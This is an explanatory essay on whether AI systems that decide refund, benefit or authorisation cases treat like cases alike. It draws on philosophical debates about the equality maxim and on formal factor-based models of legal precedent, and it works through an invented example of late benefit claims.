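# Treating like cases alike in AI judgment

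## What the requirement asks, and where it applies

Fairness requires anyone who decides many cases under one standard to treat like cases alike. If two people's situations do not differ in any way that matters, they should get the same decision. Courts have worked under this requirement for centuries, as have doctors, insurers and benefit offices, though less formally. AI systems now make or prepare some of the same decisions. Many of these systems are language models, programs that read a description of a case and write an answer.

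Some of these decisions are small and numerous, such as the refund, warranty and claim requests that Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026) had seven models decide in *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*, under policies paraphrased from those of Airbnb, Apple, Southwest and others. Others are serious. A new programme in Medicare, the US public health insurance for older and disabled people, uses AI to evaluate requests for prior authorisation, the approval that certain medical services need in advance. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, sued the government for records of the programme. Its writer Cohen (2026), in *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment*, finds that the records show widespread delays and denials of care. Hogan (2026), in *As the VA leans on automation, errors in veterans’ claims soar*, reports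 that employees of the US Department of Veterans Affairs complain that an automated tool for reviewing claims makes mistakes that can delay or deny benefits. Inconsistency is a separate fault from delay or error, and it is harder to detect because it shows only when someone compares two decisions.

### The maxim

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Equality* (2001) gives the maxim as "treat like cases as like" and locates it in Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics* and *Politics*. A separate entry in the same encyclopedia also traces it to Plato's *Laws*. In Book 5 of the *Ethics*, Aristotle treats the maxim as requiring shares to be in the same proportion as the people who receive them. He says quarrels start when equals receive unequal shares or unequals receive equal ones. The maxim can't be applied until someone specifies which features count. Aristotle notes that everyone agrees awards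 should follow merit, but supporters of democracy meant free status by "merit", supporters of oligarchy meant wealth or noble birth, and supporters of aristocracy meant excellence.

The twentieth-century legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart added a second half to the maxim, which is to treat different cases differently. *Hart on the role of justice in the concept of law* (2022) describes his idea of formal justice as combining this two-part maxim with the legal criteria underlying it. The second half is needed because a program that refuses every claim treats like cases alike, but is still unfair because it treats different cases alike too.

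Two cases are alike when no difference between them justifies a different outcome. They need not be identical, and no two real cases are. A factor is a fact about a case that counts for or against an outcome. In a benefits case, the claimant's illness might be a factor, but the colour of the envelope the claim came in is not.

### Ambiguous domains

Some questions have an answer that anyone can check, such as whether a form arrived within 60 days of a letter when both dates are known. Consistency needs little separate attention for these questions, because a system that answers them all correctly will also treat like cases alike.

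An ambiguous domain is one in which the facts and the stated standard often allow more than one defensible decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* describes a similar idea in legal theory, that of "legally indeterminate" cases, in which more than one outcome would not be wrong. The arguments on each side may be equally strong in law, or so different in kind that nobody can rank them.

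In one request from the study by Yao and colleagues, a guest rents an apartment for five nights and finds that the hot water runs out after about ten minutes of showering. The guest reports it on the first day, with a video. The host replies that the tank is small and refills in an hour, and the guest stays. The policy covers an advertised amenity that does not function but excludes minor inconveniences, and the short supply of hot water could count as either.

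Three annotators who had not written the materials judged 40 of these requests from the written policy alone. For 35 of them, the policy did not directly decide the answer. This share is high because the researchers deliberately selected close calls, keeping only the 65 of 310 candidate requests that the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had approved in 25% to 75% of four attempts. It therefore doesn't estimate how many everyday refund requests are unclear. The same annotators also judged 70 copies of requests whose facts had been altered to point plainly one way, such as no running water at all, or guests who had left the hot tap on for an hour. Their consensus matched the researchers' intended answer on all 70. So the same policy can easily decide one request but not a very similar one, and an ambiguous domain will usually contain many easy cases.

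### Four things "consistent" can mean

Language model researchers have no agreed definition of consistency. *Consistency in Language Models* (Novikova, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) surveyed work from 2019 to 2025 and found many narrow definitions, some of which contradict each other. For decisions about cases, it helps to distinguish four meanings.

The narrowest is repeat consistency, which is how often a system gives the same decision when it receives the identical input again. DeepSeek received the hot-water request six times, with the same guest, host and policy, and approved the refund three times and refused it three times.

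This can happen mainly because language models choose their words partly by chance. A model builds an answer from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it uses the text so far to give every possible next token a probability, and the software then draws one. This is called sampling, and Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains how it works. If the word "approve" has a 95% probability, about one run in twenty will go the other way. If it has 50%, six runs will all agree only about 3 times in 100. A setting called temperature makes the probabilities more or less even. Yao and colleagues ran DeepSeek at 1.0, which leaves them unchanged. Novikova and colleagues point out that high temperatures can make a model look less consistent than it is in tests of this kind, because they push the software towards tokens it would normally avoid. At a temperature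 of 0 the software always takes the most probable token, so in theory the answer should never vary, but Thinking Machines notes that commercial services still return varying answers at 0, so sampling is not the only cause.

Wording consistency is how often a system gives the same decision when someone rephrases a case without changing its relevant facts. In the survey's notation, f(X) = f(Y) whenever X and Y mean the same. Applying this takes some judgment, since someone has to check that the new wording preserves the relevant facts. For example, Airbnb's policy, as the researchers paraphrase it, gives a guest 72 hours to report a problem. Changing "reported on day 1" to "reported soon afterwards" may look harmless, but it removes a fact that could decide the claim.

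Repeat and wording consistency tend to fail on the same cases. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) tested four models, now more than a year old, on 2,939 moral dilemmas and nearly 30,000 altered versions of them. Small alterations were more likely to change a model's verdict if its verdicts on the original dilemma already varied from run to run, while decisive verdicts stayed the same. The paper attributes the variation to dilemmas that are open to several plausible judgments. If that is right, both kinds of consistency are weakest in ambiguous domains.

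Consistency can also mean giving similar outputs for similar cases, which is the maxim's concern. Here the two inputs describe different people and events, and the question is whether the differences justify different outcomes. Novikova and colleagues list one such failure, norm inconsistency, in which a model applies different norms in similar situations. Re-running each case can't detect this failure, because a model might refuse one guest a refund for hot water that ran out quickly, on every run and in every wording, and always approve a refund for a guest in the next apartment with the same problem. Someone must decide that the two stays are alike before they can call those outcomes inconsistent.

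Finally, like cases should be judged by the same standard over time and regardless of who is deciding. In the legal version of this idea, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, a later case should be decided differently from a matching earlier one only if the law has changed in between. A company that replaces its model with a newer one can change its standard without anyone choosing to. AI raters show how far two models can differ. A rater is a person or system that assigns a label or score to a case, and developers often use one language model to rate another's replies. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that such raters were reasonably consistent with themselves but still disagreed substantially with each other. An organisation that switched from one rater to another could still get consistent ratings when a case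 was repeated, yet be applying a different standard than before.

None of the four kinds of consistency guarantees a correct decision. Suppose a rule gives claimants 60 days from the day a letter reaches them, but a program counts from the date printed on the letter. A letter printed on 1 March arrives on 8 March, and the claimant files on 3 May. That is day 56 by the rule but day 63 by the program's count, so the program wrongly refuses the claim. It will make the same error on a second run, when the claimant's story is reworded, for every other claimant with the same dates, and a year from now, so it meets all four kinds of consistency.

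Real systems can also be consistent and wrong. *Evaluating Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) had models work out the order of events in stories and checked whether their answers fitted together logically. For example, if A came before B and B before C, then A must come before C. A DeepSeek model was nearly free of contradictions but wrong on 24.7% of the items it answered. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) put 30 questions about contracts to several models, twelve times each. Gemini-3.5-Flash gave the right label all twelve times on 21 of the 30. The study counts steady correctness and steady error separately, because a model that repeats one wrong label twelve times is also perfectly consistent on that question. Both studies could distinguish consistency from correctness because they had an answer key. Hard cases in an ambiguous domain may have no key, and without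 one a steady error looks the same as a settled standard.

### Terms from law, medicine and statistics

Courts have the most developed practice of deciding like cases alike. A precedent is an earlier decision that later decisions in similar cases are expected to follow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts this with personal choices, which people simply reconsider when they doubt them. A court may have to follow an old decision even when it believes the decision was mistaken.

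Distinguishing a precedent means deciding a case differently because it has a relevant fact that the precedent lacked. The encyclopedia's example concerns trust property, which a trustee holds for someone else's benefit. A trustee wrongly gives some of it away, and a court rules that the recipient, who paid nothing, must give it back. In a later case the recipient also paid nothing, but has since used the property as security for a loan. The later court may let this recipient keep it because the recipient relied on the gift, which leaves the earlier ruling in force but narrows the range of cases it covers.

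Overruling withdraws a precedent's authority, so it no longer constrains later decisions. It takes more power than distinguishing. A lower court generally cannot overrule a higher court's decision, but it may distinguish that decision if it finds a difference in the facts that supports a different result.

Medicine relies more on clinical guidelines, which are published recommendations for treating patients with a given condition. A guideline is written before the cases it applies to and states in general terms which patients it covers, whereas a precedent comes from one decided case, and later judges must work out which other cases it covers. Doctors may still depart from a guideline, for instance when a patient is allergic to the recommended drug.

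Statisticians distinguish two kinds of error in a set of decisions. Bias is error in the same direction on average, and noise is unwanted scatter among decisions that ought to be the same. A benefit office is biased if every official is too strict. It is noisy if the result depends on which official opens the file, even if the overall acceptance rate is right. The program that misread the 60-day rule was biased against claimants but had no noise.

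### A running example: the late claim

Many benefit systems set a deadline and excuse people who miss it for "good cause". US Social Security has such a rule for people who ask late for a review of a decision. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Good cause for missing the deadline to request review* gives nine examples of circumstances that may count. They include a serious illness that kept the person from getting in touch, incorrect or incomplete information from the agency, and a request for an explanation made before the deadline. The list is expressly open-ended, and the regulation doesn't assign weights to the circumstances. The Social Security Administration's manual for its judges, *Good Cause for Late Filing*, tells them to assess good cause on the circumstances of the case.

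A simplified, invented version of such a rule is easier to follow. An AI system decides whether a benefit office should accept late claims for good cause. Three factors favour acceptance: the claimant was in hospital (H), an official letter misled the claimant (M), or the claimant had sought help with the claim (S). Two count against it: a long delay (D) and an earlier warning (W). The office has one precedent, a claim with a hospital stay, a misleading letter and a long delay. The office accepted that claim and recorded the hospital stay as its reason. Two new claims have come in.

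| Factor | Precedent | Claim 1 | Claim 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital stay (H), for | yes | yes | yes |
| Misleading letter (M), for | yes | no | no |
| Sought help (S), for | no | yes | no |
| Long delay (D), against | yes | yes | yes |
| Earlier warning (W), against | no | no | yes |
| Outcome | accepted because of H | undecided | undecided |

Like the claimant in the precedent, both new claimants were in hospital and filed very late. An official inclined to accept their claims can point out that the hospital stay was the only reason recorded in the precedent. A colleague inclined to refuse can reply that the earlier claimant had also received a misleading letter, which neither new claimant did, and that the claimant in Claim 2 had been warned.

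## Why consistency matters when the right answer is unclear

The two officials who disagree over the late claims can both appeal to the maxim, one to its first half and the other to its second. The maxim can't settle their disagreement, and some legal philosophers think it never settles anything.

### Westen's argument

The best-known argument for that view comes from the law professor Peter Westen. In *The Empty Idea of Equality* (1982), Westen splits the maxim into a finding that two people are alike and a judgment that they ought to be treated the same. He then asks what "alike" could mean.

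In the maxim "treat like cases alike," "like" has to mean alike in a respect that matters morally. No two people are alike in every respect, so on that reading the maxim would apply to nobody. Everybody resembles everybody else in some respect, so if any resemblance were enough, the maxim would require the same treatment for everyone, which is absurd. Westen accepts the moral reading but points out that people, not nature, sort people into morally equal groups, and they do so by adopting a standard for who should receive what. Two people are alike in this sense when the standard prescribes the same treatment for both.

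Finally, we substitute that definition into the maxim, which becomes a rule to give the same treatment to people for whom the standard prescribes the same treatment. Anyone who applies the standard correctly will do that anyway.

Peters (1996), in *Foolish Consistency*, illustrates this with a statute that lets people practise law if, and only if, they pass the bar exam. Two candidates may be the same height or share a taste in clothes, but the statute makes passing the exam the only relevant similarity. If both passed, each may practise under the statute, and nobody has to compare them.

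Westen concludes that lawyers and philosophers should stop using the idea of equality, because it adds nothing once we have the standard and it causes confusion. On this view, the two officials should argue about whether a hospital stay is enough to excuse a long delay, instead of asking whether the new claims resemble the precedent.

### What the replies save

Chemerinsky (1983), in *In Defense of Equality*, objects that Westen has shown only that equality is insufficient by itself, which was already obvious. Chemerinsky thinks we still need equality, because we can't learn from any other concept that treating people differently matters. One of his examples, which Peters recounts, is a case from nineteenth-century San Francisco. The city's ordinance on laundry permits was neutrally worded, but its board of supervisors refused every Chinese applicant and granted permits to 79 of 80 white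 applicants.

Peters replies that refusing people a permit for being Chinese, as the board did, would be unjust even if no white person had ever applied, so the difference in treatment isn't what made it wrong. He seems right, but the comparison was still a good way to discover the injustice. The ordinance didn't mention race, and an applicant who saw only his own refusal would have struggled to prove the reason for it. Peters allows that a complaint of inequality can draw attention to an injustice. So comparing outcomes can help detect errors, even if the difference between them is not itself the error.

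In *The Substance of Equality*, Waldron (1991) accepts much of Westen's argument. If police break up every demonstration by black citizens and leave white demonstrators alone, the black demonstrators want their right to assemble. A ban on all demonstrations would treat everyone equally but would not satisfy them. But Waldron thinks people often return to equality when they argue about which standard to adopt. Suppose a new democracy considers counting graduates' votes twice. Supporters can say they apply the same educational test to everyone. Opponents may answer that all citizens have equal worth and deserve equal respect, a belief whose content doesn't come from the maxim that like cases should be treated alike.

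Another objection targets the claim that applying the standard is enough to decide a case. In *Comment On "Empty Ideas"*, Burton (1982) imagines a state that makes it a crime to hang the governor in effigy. The US Constitution forbids laws abridging the freedom of speech, but it doesn't specify whether hanging an effigy counts as speech. A court has to ask whether it is importantly like other activities that the Constitution protects, such as a public speech criticising the governor, so applying the rule already involves judging likeness. Burton argues that if equality is empty because it depends on something outside itself, then so are rules. He would rather reject Westen's method than give up both equality and rules.

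How much comparing cases matters depends on the rule. Deciding whether someone "passed the bar exam" takes almost no comparison with other cases, while deciding whether someone had "good cause" takes a great deal. Westen's argument therefore works best for precise standards and worst in ambiguous domains.

Kent Greenawalt, who also replied to Westen in 1983, looked for a case in which the maxim changes what a judge should do. He imagined identical twins with identical backgrounds who have each committed a burglary and are equally to blame. It is unclear whether they deserve probation or prison. One judge gives the first twin probation. A second judge, who sentences the other twin, thinks prison would have been right for both. Greenawalt argues that the second judge now has a reason to choose probation. That reason can't come from the sentencing standard, because the judge thinks the standard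 supports prison.

As Peters states it, the principle behind such examples is that the mere fact that one person received a certain treatment is a reason to give it to another person in the same situation. He grants that this version isn't circular but rejects it, partly because it would spread mistakes. If a clerical error let one candidate into the legal profession with a failing score, the next candidate with that score would have an argument for admission too. *Precedent and Fairness*, by contrast, defends a version of the maxim as a requirement of fairness.

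Peters also thinks his principle could matter only after someone has received the wrong treatment. He reasons that if two people in identical situations get different outcomes, at least one outcome must be unjust, since the same criteria apply to both people. This follows only if the criteria always determine a single outcome, and in an ambiguous domain they often don't.

### Cases that reasons do not settle

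In *Should Like Cases Be Treated Alike?* (2004), the legal philosopher Andrei Marmor argues that if reasons settle two similar cases, they will produce similar rulings even without the maxim that like cases should be treated alike. He therefore looks for the maxim's separate effect in cases where reasons leave more than one outcome open. Two courts can then decide identical cases differently without either being wrong, and Marmor asks whether the second court should still follow the first just because the cases are alike.

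He describes three kinds of open case. One is an arbitrary choice within a range. Suppose that any sentence from 8 to 12 years is proportionate for a certain armed robbery, and that nothing favours one figure over another. One court gives a robber 10 years, and another gives 12 to a robber whose case is the same in every relevant respect. The second robber can't complain that 12 years is too long in itself, only that he got two years more than the first, and it isn't obvious whether that complaint should count.

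A court may also have to choose between values, as when one ruling would do more for economic efficiency and somewhat less for the environment, and the alternative would do the reverse. Marmor supposes that these options are incommensurable, meaning that neither is better and they aren't equally good.

Vague moral terms also produce open cases. A teacher may encourage a troubled student by slightly exaggerating the student's talents. With enough exaggeration the praise becomes dishonest, but nobody can identify the point where that happens. A court that has to rule on a statement in this borderline area can't find the answer in the meaning of "honest".

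Late claims can raise all of these problems. The term "long delay" is vague. If the office replaces it with a number, a 90-day cut-off may be no better or worse than a 100-day one. A hospital stay bears on the claimant's hardship, while an earlier warning bears on their responsibility, and officials may have no scale for comparing the two.

### Marmor's arguments for and against uniformity

Marmor finds two arguments for following the earlier decision anyway. The first is that people benefit from seeing that the courts treat them like everyone else. The robber who got 12 years may suspect that the judge was prejudiced against him. The judge can't dispel the suspicion by explaining why 12 years was better than 10, because it wasn't. If the judge had to follow the earlier sentence, the robber would have less reason to suspect prejudice. Marmor adds that uniform decisions have symbolic value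 because they publicly affirm that people are equal before the law.

He considers this a fairly weak argument. Requiring uniformity takes away discretion, which is part of what we need judges for. Published reasons and rights of appeal may reassure people at least as well. A judge who really is prejudiced can also find some difference between the present case and earlier ones. That last objection is weaker when someone can examine many decisions together. Even if a judge can explain away any one departure, a long series of them may show a pattern, as it did with the San Francisco laundries.

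The second argument is that people rely on earlier decisions. Marmor notices that this is circular, because nobody can legitimately expect courts to follow precedent in a system where they don't. But a legal system could start following precedent to create expectations that people can use. Whether this is worth doing depends on the field. Taxes should be predictable because people plan around them. Marmor sees no similar need to predict punishments precisely, as long as they stay within a fair range, because the criminal law isn't there to help people calculate whether a crime is worth the penalty. He may be dismissing this need too quickly, since an accurate forecast of the sentence would help a defendant decide whether to plead guilty.

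Marmor's first argument against uniformity is that courts may learn more if they try different rulings in similar cases. The social effects of a ruling can take years or decades to become clear. He points out that most federal systems already allow this kind of experiment to some extent, because courts in one region don't have to follow those in another. But he says courts can learn from it only if someone monitors the effects.

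Marmor's other argument is that people want different things. Two options can be incommensurable even though people care deeply about which one they get. He gives the example of choosing between life as an academic and life as a merchant banker. He doesn't think either is better, but his preference for academic life isn't arbitrary. Similarly, courts might serve populations with different needs and preferences by choosing differently between efficiency and the environment.

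If one region's preferences justify a different ruling there, then the two regions' cases differ in a relevant respect, and the maxim doesn't require the same outcome. This argument is a good reason to let decision-makers consider local preferences, but it doesn't show that they should decide cases differently when those preferences are the same too.

Both of Marmor's arguments against uniformity apply only to variation that somebody chooses for a purpose, not to differences that arise because one judge happened to hear the case instead of another.

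Marmor distinguishes these questions from reasoning by analogy. Suppose a court orders car manufacturers to disclose the technical details of their safety features. If the reason for that order applies equally to mechanical toys, a later court can extend it to toy manufacturers. The shared reason justifies the extension, as in Westen's account.

Sometimes the later court has only a reason similar to the earlier court's. Marmor imagines a ruling that clauses limiting liability in standard contracts must be reasonable, because one side has more information and bargaining power. A later case concerns damages that such contracts fix in advance. The earlier reason doesn't directly cover these damages, but a court might limit them out of a similar concern for the weaker side. Marmor accepts that coherence can justify this, and that the maxim has some force here. But this justification requires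 a large body of decisions that point the same way, because any two rulings that don't contradict each other will fit into some coherent scheme. The benefit office has only one precedent, which is far too few for this argument.

He reaches no general verdict. There are good reasons to decide some open cases alike and good reasons to decide others differently.

### If the maxim were a strict rule

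Johnson and Jordan (2025), in *Should Like Cases be Decided Alike?*, state the maxim formally and derive two well-known principles directly from it: Aristotle's principle of proportionality and the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's principle of integrity, which requires the law's separate decisions to cohere with each other. They conclude that the maxim is not vacuous.

This is a change from Johnson's 2018 working version, which examined definitions of the maxim from Aristotle, Hart, Dworkin and the political philosopher John Rawls. There he concluded that the maxim was "always either unhelpful or pernicious" and gave no moral reason for any particular decision. He allowed that it might be useful in practice, but only in serving other values.

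In their 2025 article, Johnson and Jordan find that the maxim would decide far more cases than we would want, often in ways that most philosophers and legal theorists would consider untenable. They are therefore unsure what place it should have in law or political philosophy.

A consistency requirement that looks modest can end up covering very different cases. Suppose the benefit office must give the same outcome to any two claims that differ only by a single day's delay. If it accepts a claim that is 10 days late, it must also accept one that is 11 days late, then 12, and eventually one that is ten years late. If the outcome were a sum of money, the office could avoid this by reducing the payment by a small fixed amount for each day of delay. But if it can only accept or refuse, it must either treat two nearly identical claims differently at some point or treat every delay the same.

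Formal statements of the maxim are also open to Westen's objection. The 2018 version draws on metric spaces, which are collections of items with a defined distance between every two of them, but someone has to decide what makes two cases close. For example, whether one day of delay is a smaller difference than one earlier warning depends on what is relevant, which can't be settled mathematically.

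### Treating unlike cases alike

Marmor's examples involve cases that are the same in every relevant respect. Schauer, in *On Treating Unlike Cases Alike*, argues that courts rarely face such cases, so "treat like cases alike" describes precedent poorly. A later case usually resembles the earlier one in some ways and differs in others. Following the precedent means treating the similarities as decisive and ignoring the differences, even relevant ones.

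Schauer's example is US Supreme Court justice Potter Stewart, who dissented in *Griswold v. Connecticut*, which struck down a ban on contraceptives. Stewart later joined the majority in *Roe v. Wade*, on abortion, largely because he accepted *Griswold* as a precedent. Contraception and abortion plainly differ, but Stewart put them in the same category. Schauer compares this to pass/fail grading, which gives excellent and barely adequate work the same mark.

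Schauer thinks treating unlike cases alike can be worthwhile because it makes decisions more stable and predictable, and leads judges with different views to similar decisions. One could reply that, once stability counts as a reason, the remaining differences no longer justify different outcomes, so the cases are alike after all. Anyone who says this keeps the wording of the maxim but accepts his main point, because someone has still chosen to disregard a difference that would otherwise have mattered.

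### Late claims at scale

None of these writers discusses an automated benefit office, so applying their arguments to one is an inference. Suppose the office receives 1,000 claims a year with the same factors as Claim 2: a hospital stay, a long delay and an earlier warning. The rule and the precedent leave the outcome open, and the AI system has a 50% chance of accepting each claim. About 500 claimants would succeed and about 500 would fail, though their recorded factors are the same.

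Westen's argument suggests that the office should first try to settle the standard. It can decide whether a hospital stay outweighs an earlier warning and write the answer down. If the system then departs from that answer, it has simply misapplied a rule. But the office can't settle everything this way, because the new rule's wording will also have borderline cases.

Marmor's arguments against uniformity do little to justify inconsistent decisions by the system on the claims that remain open, because random variation in which token the software draws is neither a policy test nor a response to what a community wants. An office that wants to experiment can do so deliberately, for example by accepting all such claims in one region for a year and checking how many of those claimants met the other conditions for the benefit.

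The argument from visible equal treatment is stronger for AI judgment than for the courts Marmor discussed. He thought published reasons could reassure people instead, but a language model can write a plausible reason for either outcome. A refused claimant who reads that reason still won't know why someone with the same facts succeeded. Explaining that the model had selected a different word by chance would hardly reassure anyone.

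Predictability matters less because people don't plan hospital stays around a filing deadline, and the office has no reason to help claimants work out how late they can safely be. Predictability would still help someone who has just left hospital decide whether a late claim is worth making.

Uniformity is also risky at this scale. If the office later concludes that it should have accepted these claims, a system that always refused them will have turned away 1,000 people a year instead of about 500. The mistake would also be harder to notice, because 1,000 refusals look like a rule and lack the even split that would show an auditor that something is unsettled. The claims may also be less alike than their recorded factors, as Schauer's argument would suggest. "Hospital stay" could cover both a claimant who was unconscious for two months and one who was in for two nights. Before making the outcomes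 uniform, the office should therefore run the system several times on a sample of claims and have a person read the files on which its answers differ.

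## Deciding which cases are alike

The benefit office needs a method for comparing claims before it can tell whether Claims 1 and 2 are like its precedent. Legal theorists and computer scientists who study precedent compare the reasons on each side of a case. Researchers on fairness in machine learning instead assign a distance to every pair of cases and limit how differently a system may treat cases that are close together.

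### Arguing from factors

Two early programs for arguing from precedent, HYPO (1987) and the later CATO, described US trade secret disputes by their legally relevant features. These included whether the defendant had bribed one of the plaintiff's employees, which helps the plaintiff, and whether the plaintiff had already told outsiders the secret, which helps the defendant.

Prakken, in *A Formal Analysis of some Factor- and Precedent-based Accounts of Precedential Constraint*, summarises the moves available in these programs. In CATO, one side cites a precedent that had the outcome it wants and shares at least one helpful factor with the present case. The other side can answer with a counterexample, a precedent it can cite for the opposite outcome. It can also distinguish the precedent because the present case lacks a factor that helped the winner or has a new factor that favours the other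 side.

The two officials have been arguing this way all along, one by citing the precedent and the other by showing how the current case differs from it. Neither has a counterexample, because the office has only one precedent.

HYPO and CATO produced arguments for each side of a case without working out which side should win. An official could use them to prepare an argument, but not to determine whether the office's precedent left it any choice. The philosopher John Horty took up that question in 2011, and most later formal work builds on his answer.

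### The result model and the reason model

Horty represents a case as a set of factors, a rule and an outcome. The rule gives the reason for the decision, which is one or more factors that were present and favoured the outcome. It doesn't hold without exception. "Accept if the claimant was in hospital" means that a hospital stay counts towards acceptance, though other factors may outweigh it. Using the letters from the earlier table, the office's precedent is:

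⟨{H, M, D}, {H}, accept⟩

Mullins (2026), in *Distinguishing and Reinterpreting in the Reason Model of Precedent*, sets out two accounts of how a precedent constrains later cases. One is the result model, which ignores the reason recorded for the decision. Under this model, a precedent binds only cases that are at least as strong for the side that won. The new case must have every factor that favoured the winner in the precedent, and no factor favouring the loser that the precedent lacked.

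Suppose someone files a claim with a hospital stay, a misleading letter, a request for help and a long delay. The office must accept it, because it has everything that favoured the earlier claimant and nothing new against it. Claim 1 lacks the misleading letter. The claimant did ask for help, which the earlier claimant hadn't done, but the result model doesn't let one factor make up for another, so the earlier case doesn't settle the claim. It doesn't settle Claim 2 either, because the letter is missing there too and the claimant had been warned, which counts against the claim and wasn't true of the earlier claimant.

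Under the reason model, a decision ranks the winning reason above all the reasons present for the losing side. The office accepted the precedent because of the hospital stay, despite the long delay, so it ranked the hospital stay above the delay, written {D} < {H}. Any larger set of favourable factors that includes the hospital stay also ranks above the delay. The office may then make any decision that doesn't contradict its existing rankings.

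In Claim 1, the delay is the only possible reason to refuse. To refuse, the office would have to rank the delay above every favourable factor, including the hospital stay, but in the precedent it ranked the hospital stay above the delay. So the office must accept Claim 1. The missing letter doesn't matter, because the office didn't rely on the letter in the precedent.

Claim 2 has two factors against it, the delay and an earlier warning. If the office refused because of the delay alone, it would contradict its precedent, as before. But it can refuse because of the warning, or because of the warning and the delay together, since the precedent involved no warning and so didn't rank anything above a warning. The office can also accept the claim.

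| Factors in the claim | Result model | Reason model |
|---|---|---|
| H, M, S, D | must accept | must accept |
| H, S, D (Claim 1) | open | must accept |
| H, D, W (Claim 2) | open | open, but a refusal must rely on W |
| M, D | open | open |

Prakken proves that if the precedents don't contradict each other, a program can find out whether an outcome is compulsory by looking for a precedent with that outcome that passes two checks, without comparing rankings. The new case must contain every factor in the precedent's reason, and the precedent must have contained every factor that counts against the outcome in the new case. Claim 1 passes both checks, and Claim 2 fails the second because of the warning.

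The office's choice of reason in Claim 2 will affect later claims. If it refuses because of the warning alone, it has ranked the warning above a hospital stay, so it must also refuse the next claimant who was in hospital and had been warned, even if that person filed only slightly late. If its reason is the warning and the long delay together, it can still decide the next claim either way. A broader reason, such as the warning alone, settles more cases in advance, including some that nobody has thought about.

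The reason model depends on the office treating the recorded reason as a commitment and checking later decisions against it. The reason doesn't have to describe how the system actually reached its answer, which matters if a language model writes the reasons.

### Rereading the precedent

An official who wants to refuse Claim 1 could also say that the office must really have accepted the earlier claim because of the hospital stay and the misleading letter together. Mullins calls this restrictive reinterpretation. The later decision-maker replaces the stated reason with a larger set of factors from the earlier case, so the precedent applies to fewer cases.

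Courts also decide which cases are alike. Under an old English doctrine called common employment, an employer wasn't liable when one employee injured another. Mullins writes that before the doctrine was abolished, the House of Lords avoided it by reading the earlier precedents as covering only employees engaged in the same activity.

If the official's rereading succeeds, Claim 1 no longer contains the precedent's whole reason, so the office may refuse the claim. Officials could reread every precedent this way, until each one's reason included every factor that favoured its outcome. Mullins proves that the reason model would then require exactly the same outcomes as the result model, so the reasons the office wrote down would no longer constrain anyone.

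Mullins still thinks the reason model is worth keeping. Distinguishing a precedent adds to what the office has settled. If the office refuses Claim 2 because of the warning, the hospital stay still ranks above the delay, and the warning now ranks above the hospital stay. Restrictive reinterpretation removes information, because nobody can infer any longer that a hospital stay alone outranks a long delay. Mullins therefore classes it as a constrained kind of overruling and sees good reasons to allow it only where the decision-maker also has the power to overrule.

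He adds that a reason becomes harder to reinterpret once people have used it repeatedly. Suppose the office has accepted Claim 1 because of the hospital stay. An official who now says that the first precedent depended on the letter can't say the same about Claim 1, which involved no letter. The official could reinterpret the first precedent and leave Claim 1 alone, but this would look opportunistic.

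Courts observe these limits partly through professional restraint. An office that uses an AI system can enforce them more strictly by storing each reason in a fixed form that only certain officials can change. The system may then distinguish precedents but not reinterpret them.

The official might also argue that the absence of a misleading letter is itself a reason to refuse. Claim 1 would then have a factor against it that the precedent lacked, so the official could refuse it. If the office treated every missing favourable factor this way, each would become a new reason to refuse, and the reason model would again require only what the result model requires.

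Counting a factor's absence is sometimes sensible, but Mullins gives an example where it isn't. Bribing a rival's employee counts against the defendant in a trade secrets case, but not having bribed anyone doesn't count in the defendant's favour. Also, a claim file that doesn't mention a misleading letter doesn't show there wasn't one. Horty suggests deciding for each factor whether its absence should count. This seems right, though the office then has to make another set of judgments before it can compare any cases.

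### Choosing and grading the factors

Both models need someone to choose a list of factors first. This is Westen's point again, since the list already contains most of the standard. If the office hadn't listed earlier warnings, Claim 2 would have looked just like a claim with a hospital stay and a long delay, and the reason model would have required the office to accept it. Someone also has to decide which factors are present in each file. If a language model does this and classifies "I was in and out of hospital" as a hospital stay on one run but not on the next, the decisions will vary even if the office applies the reason model perfectly.

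Many factors are also matters of degree, such as the length of a delay, and researchers in this field call them dimensions. In Prakken's tax example, a court must decide whether someone who worked abroad has changed their fiscal domicile, the place where they count as resident for tax. In the precedent, the taxpayer was abroad for 30 months and earned 60% of their income there, and the court found that their domicile had changed. A later taxpayer was abroad for 24 months and earned 75% there.

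Under the result model, the precedent doesn't bind the later court, because the second stay was shorter. But suppose the first court had ruled that 12 months is long enough for someone who earns 60% abroad. The second taxpayer passes both thresholds comfortably, so it would be odd if the later court could still decide differently. Horty's 2019 extension of the reason model to dimensions allowed this and gave the same results as the result model. He revised it in 2020 to avoid the problem.

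In Prakken's alternative, the court sets a threshold on every dimension, and later cases that meet all the thresholds must be decided the same way. The court only needs to know which direction on each dimension favors which side. It doesn't have to decide whether a stay of 12 months is in itself a reason for or against a change of domicile, which is often hard to say. The benefit office could, for example, record that a hospital stay of at least 30 nights excuses a delay of up to 120 days.

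Precedents may also contradict each other. An office that has let a language model decide close claims by chance will have accepted many claims and refused many others with the same factors. Taken literally, the reason model would then allow no decision, since every decision would leave the record inconsistent. In *Precedential Constraint Derived from Inconsistent Case Bases*, Canavotto develops Horty's suggestion that a new decision must not add any contradiction that the record doesn't already contain. Canavotto proves that this rule always allows at least one decision and never requires opposite outcomes in the same case.

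Even a contradictory record can settle some new cases. Suppose the office has decided two claims whose only relevant factors were a hospital stay and a long delay. It accepted one because of the hospital stay and refused the other because of the delay. It could decide a third such claim either way. But it must accept Claim 1, in which the claimant also asked for help. Refusing it would rank the delay above a hospital stay and a request for help together. Neither old decision did that, and it would contradict the earlier acceptance.

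It is also practical to check. With 20 factors on each side, there are about a trillion ways to pair a set of favourable factors with a set of unfavourable ones, but Canavotto's shortcut takes at most 2,000 comparisons for a record of 1,000 cases, however many factors there are.

### Measuring distance instead

The models of precedent leave many pairs of cases unranked. Sometimes neither of two claims is at least as strong as the other, and the outcome of a claim with an unfamiliar factor often remains open. If a distance is defined for every pair of cases, a system can compare any two.

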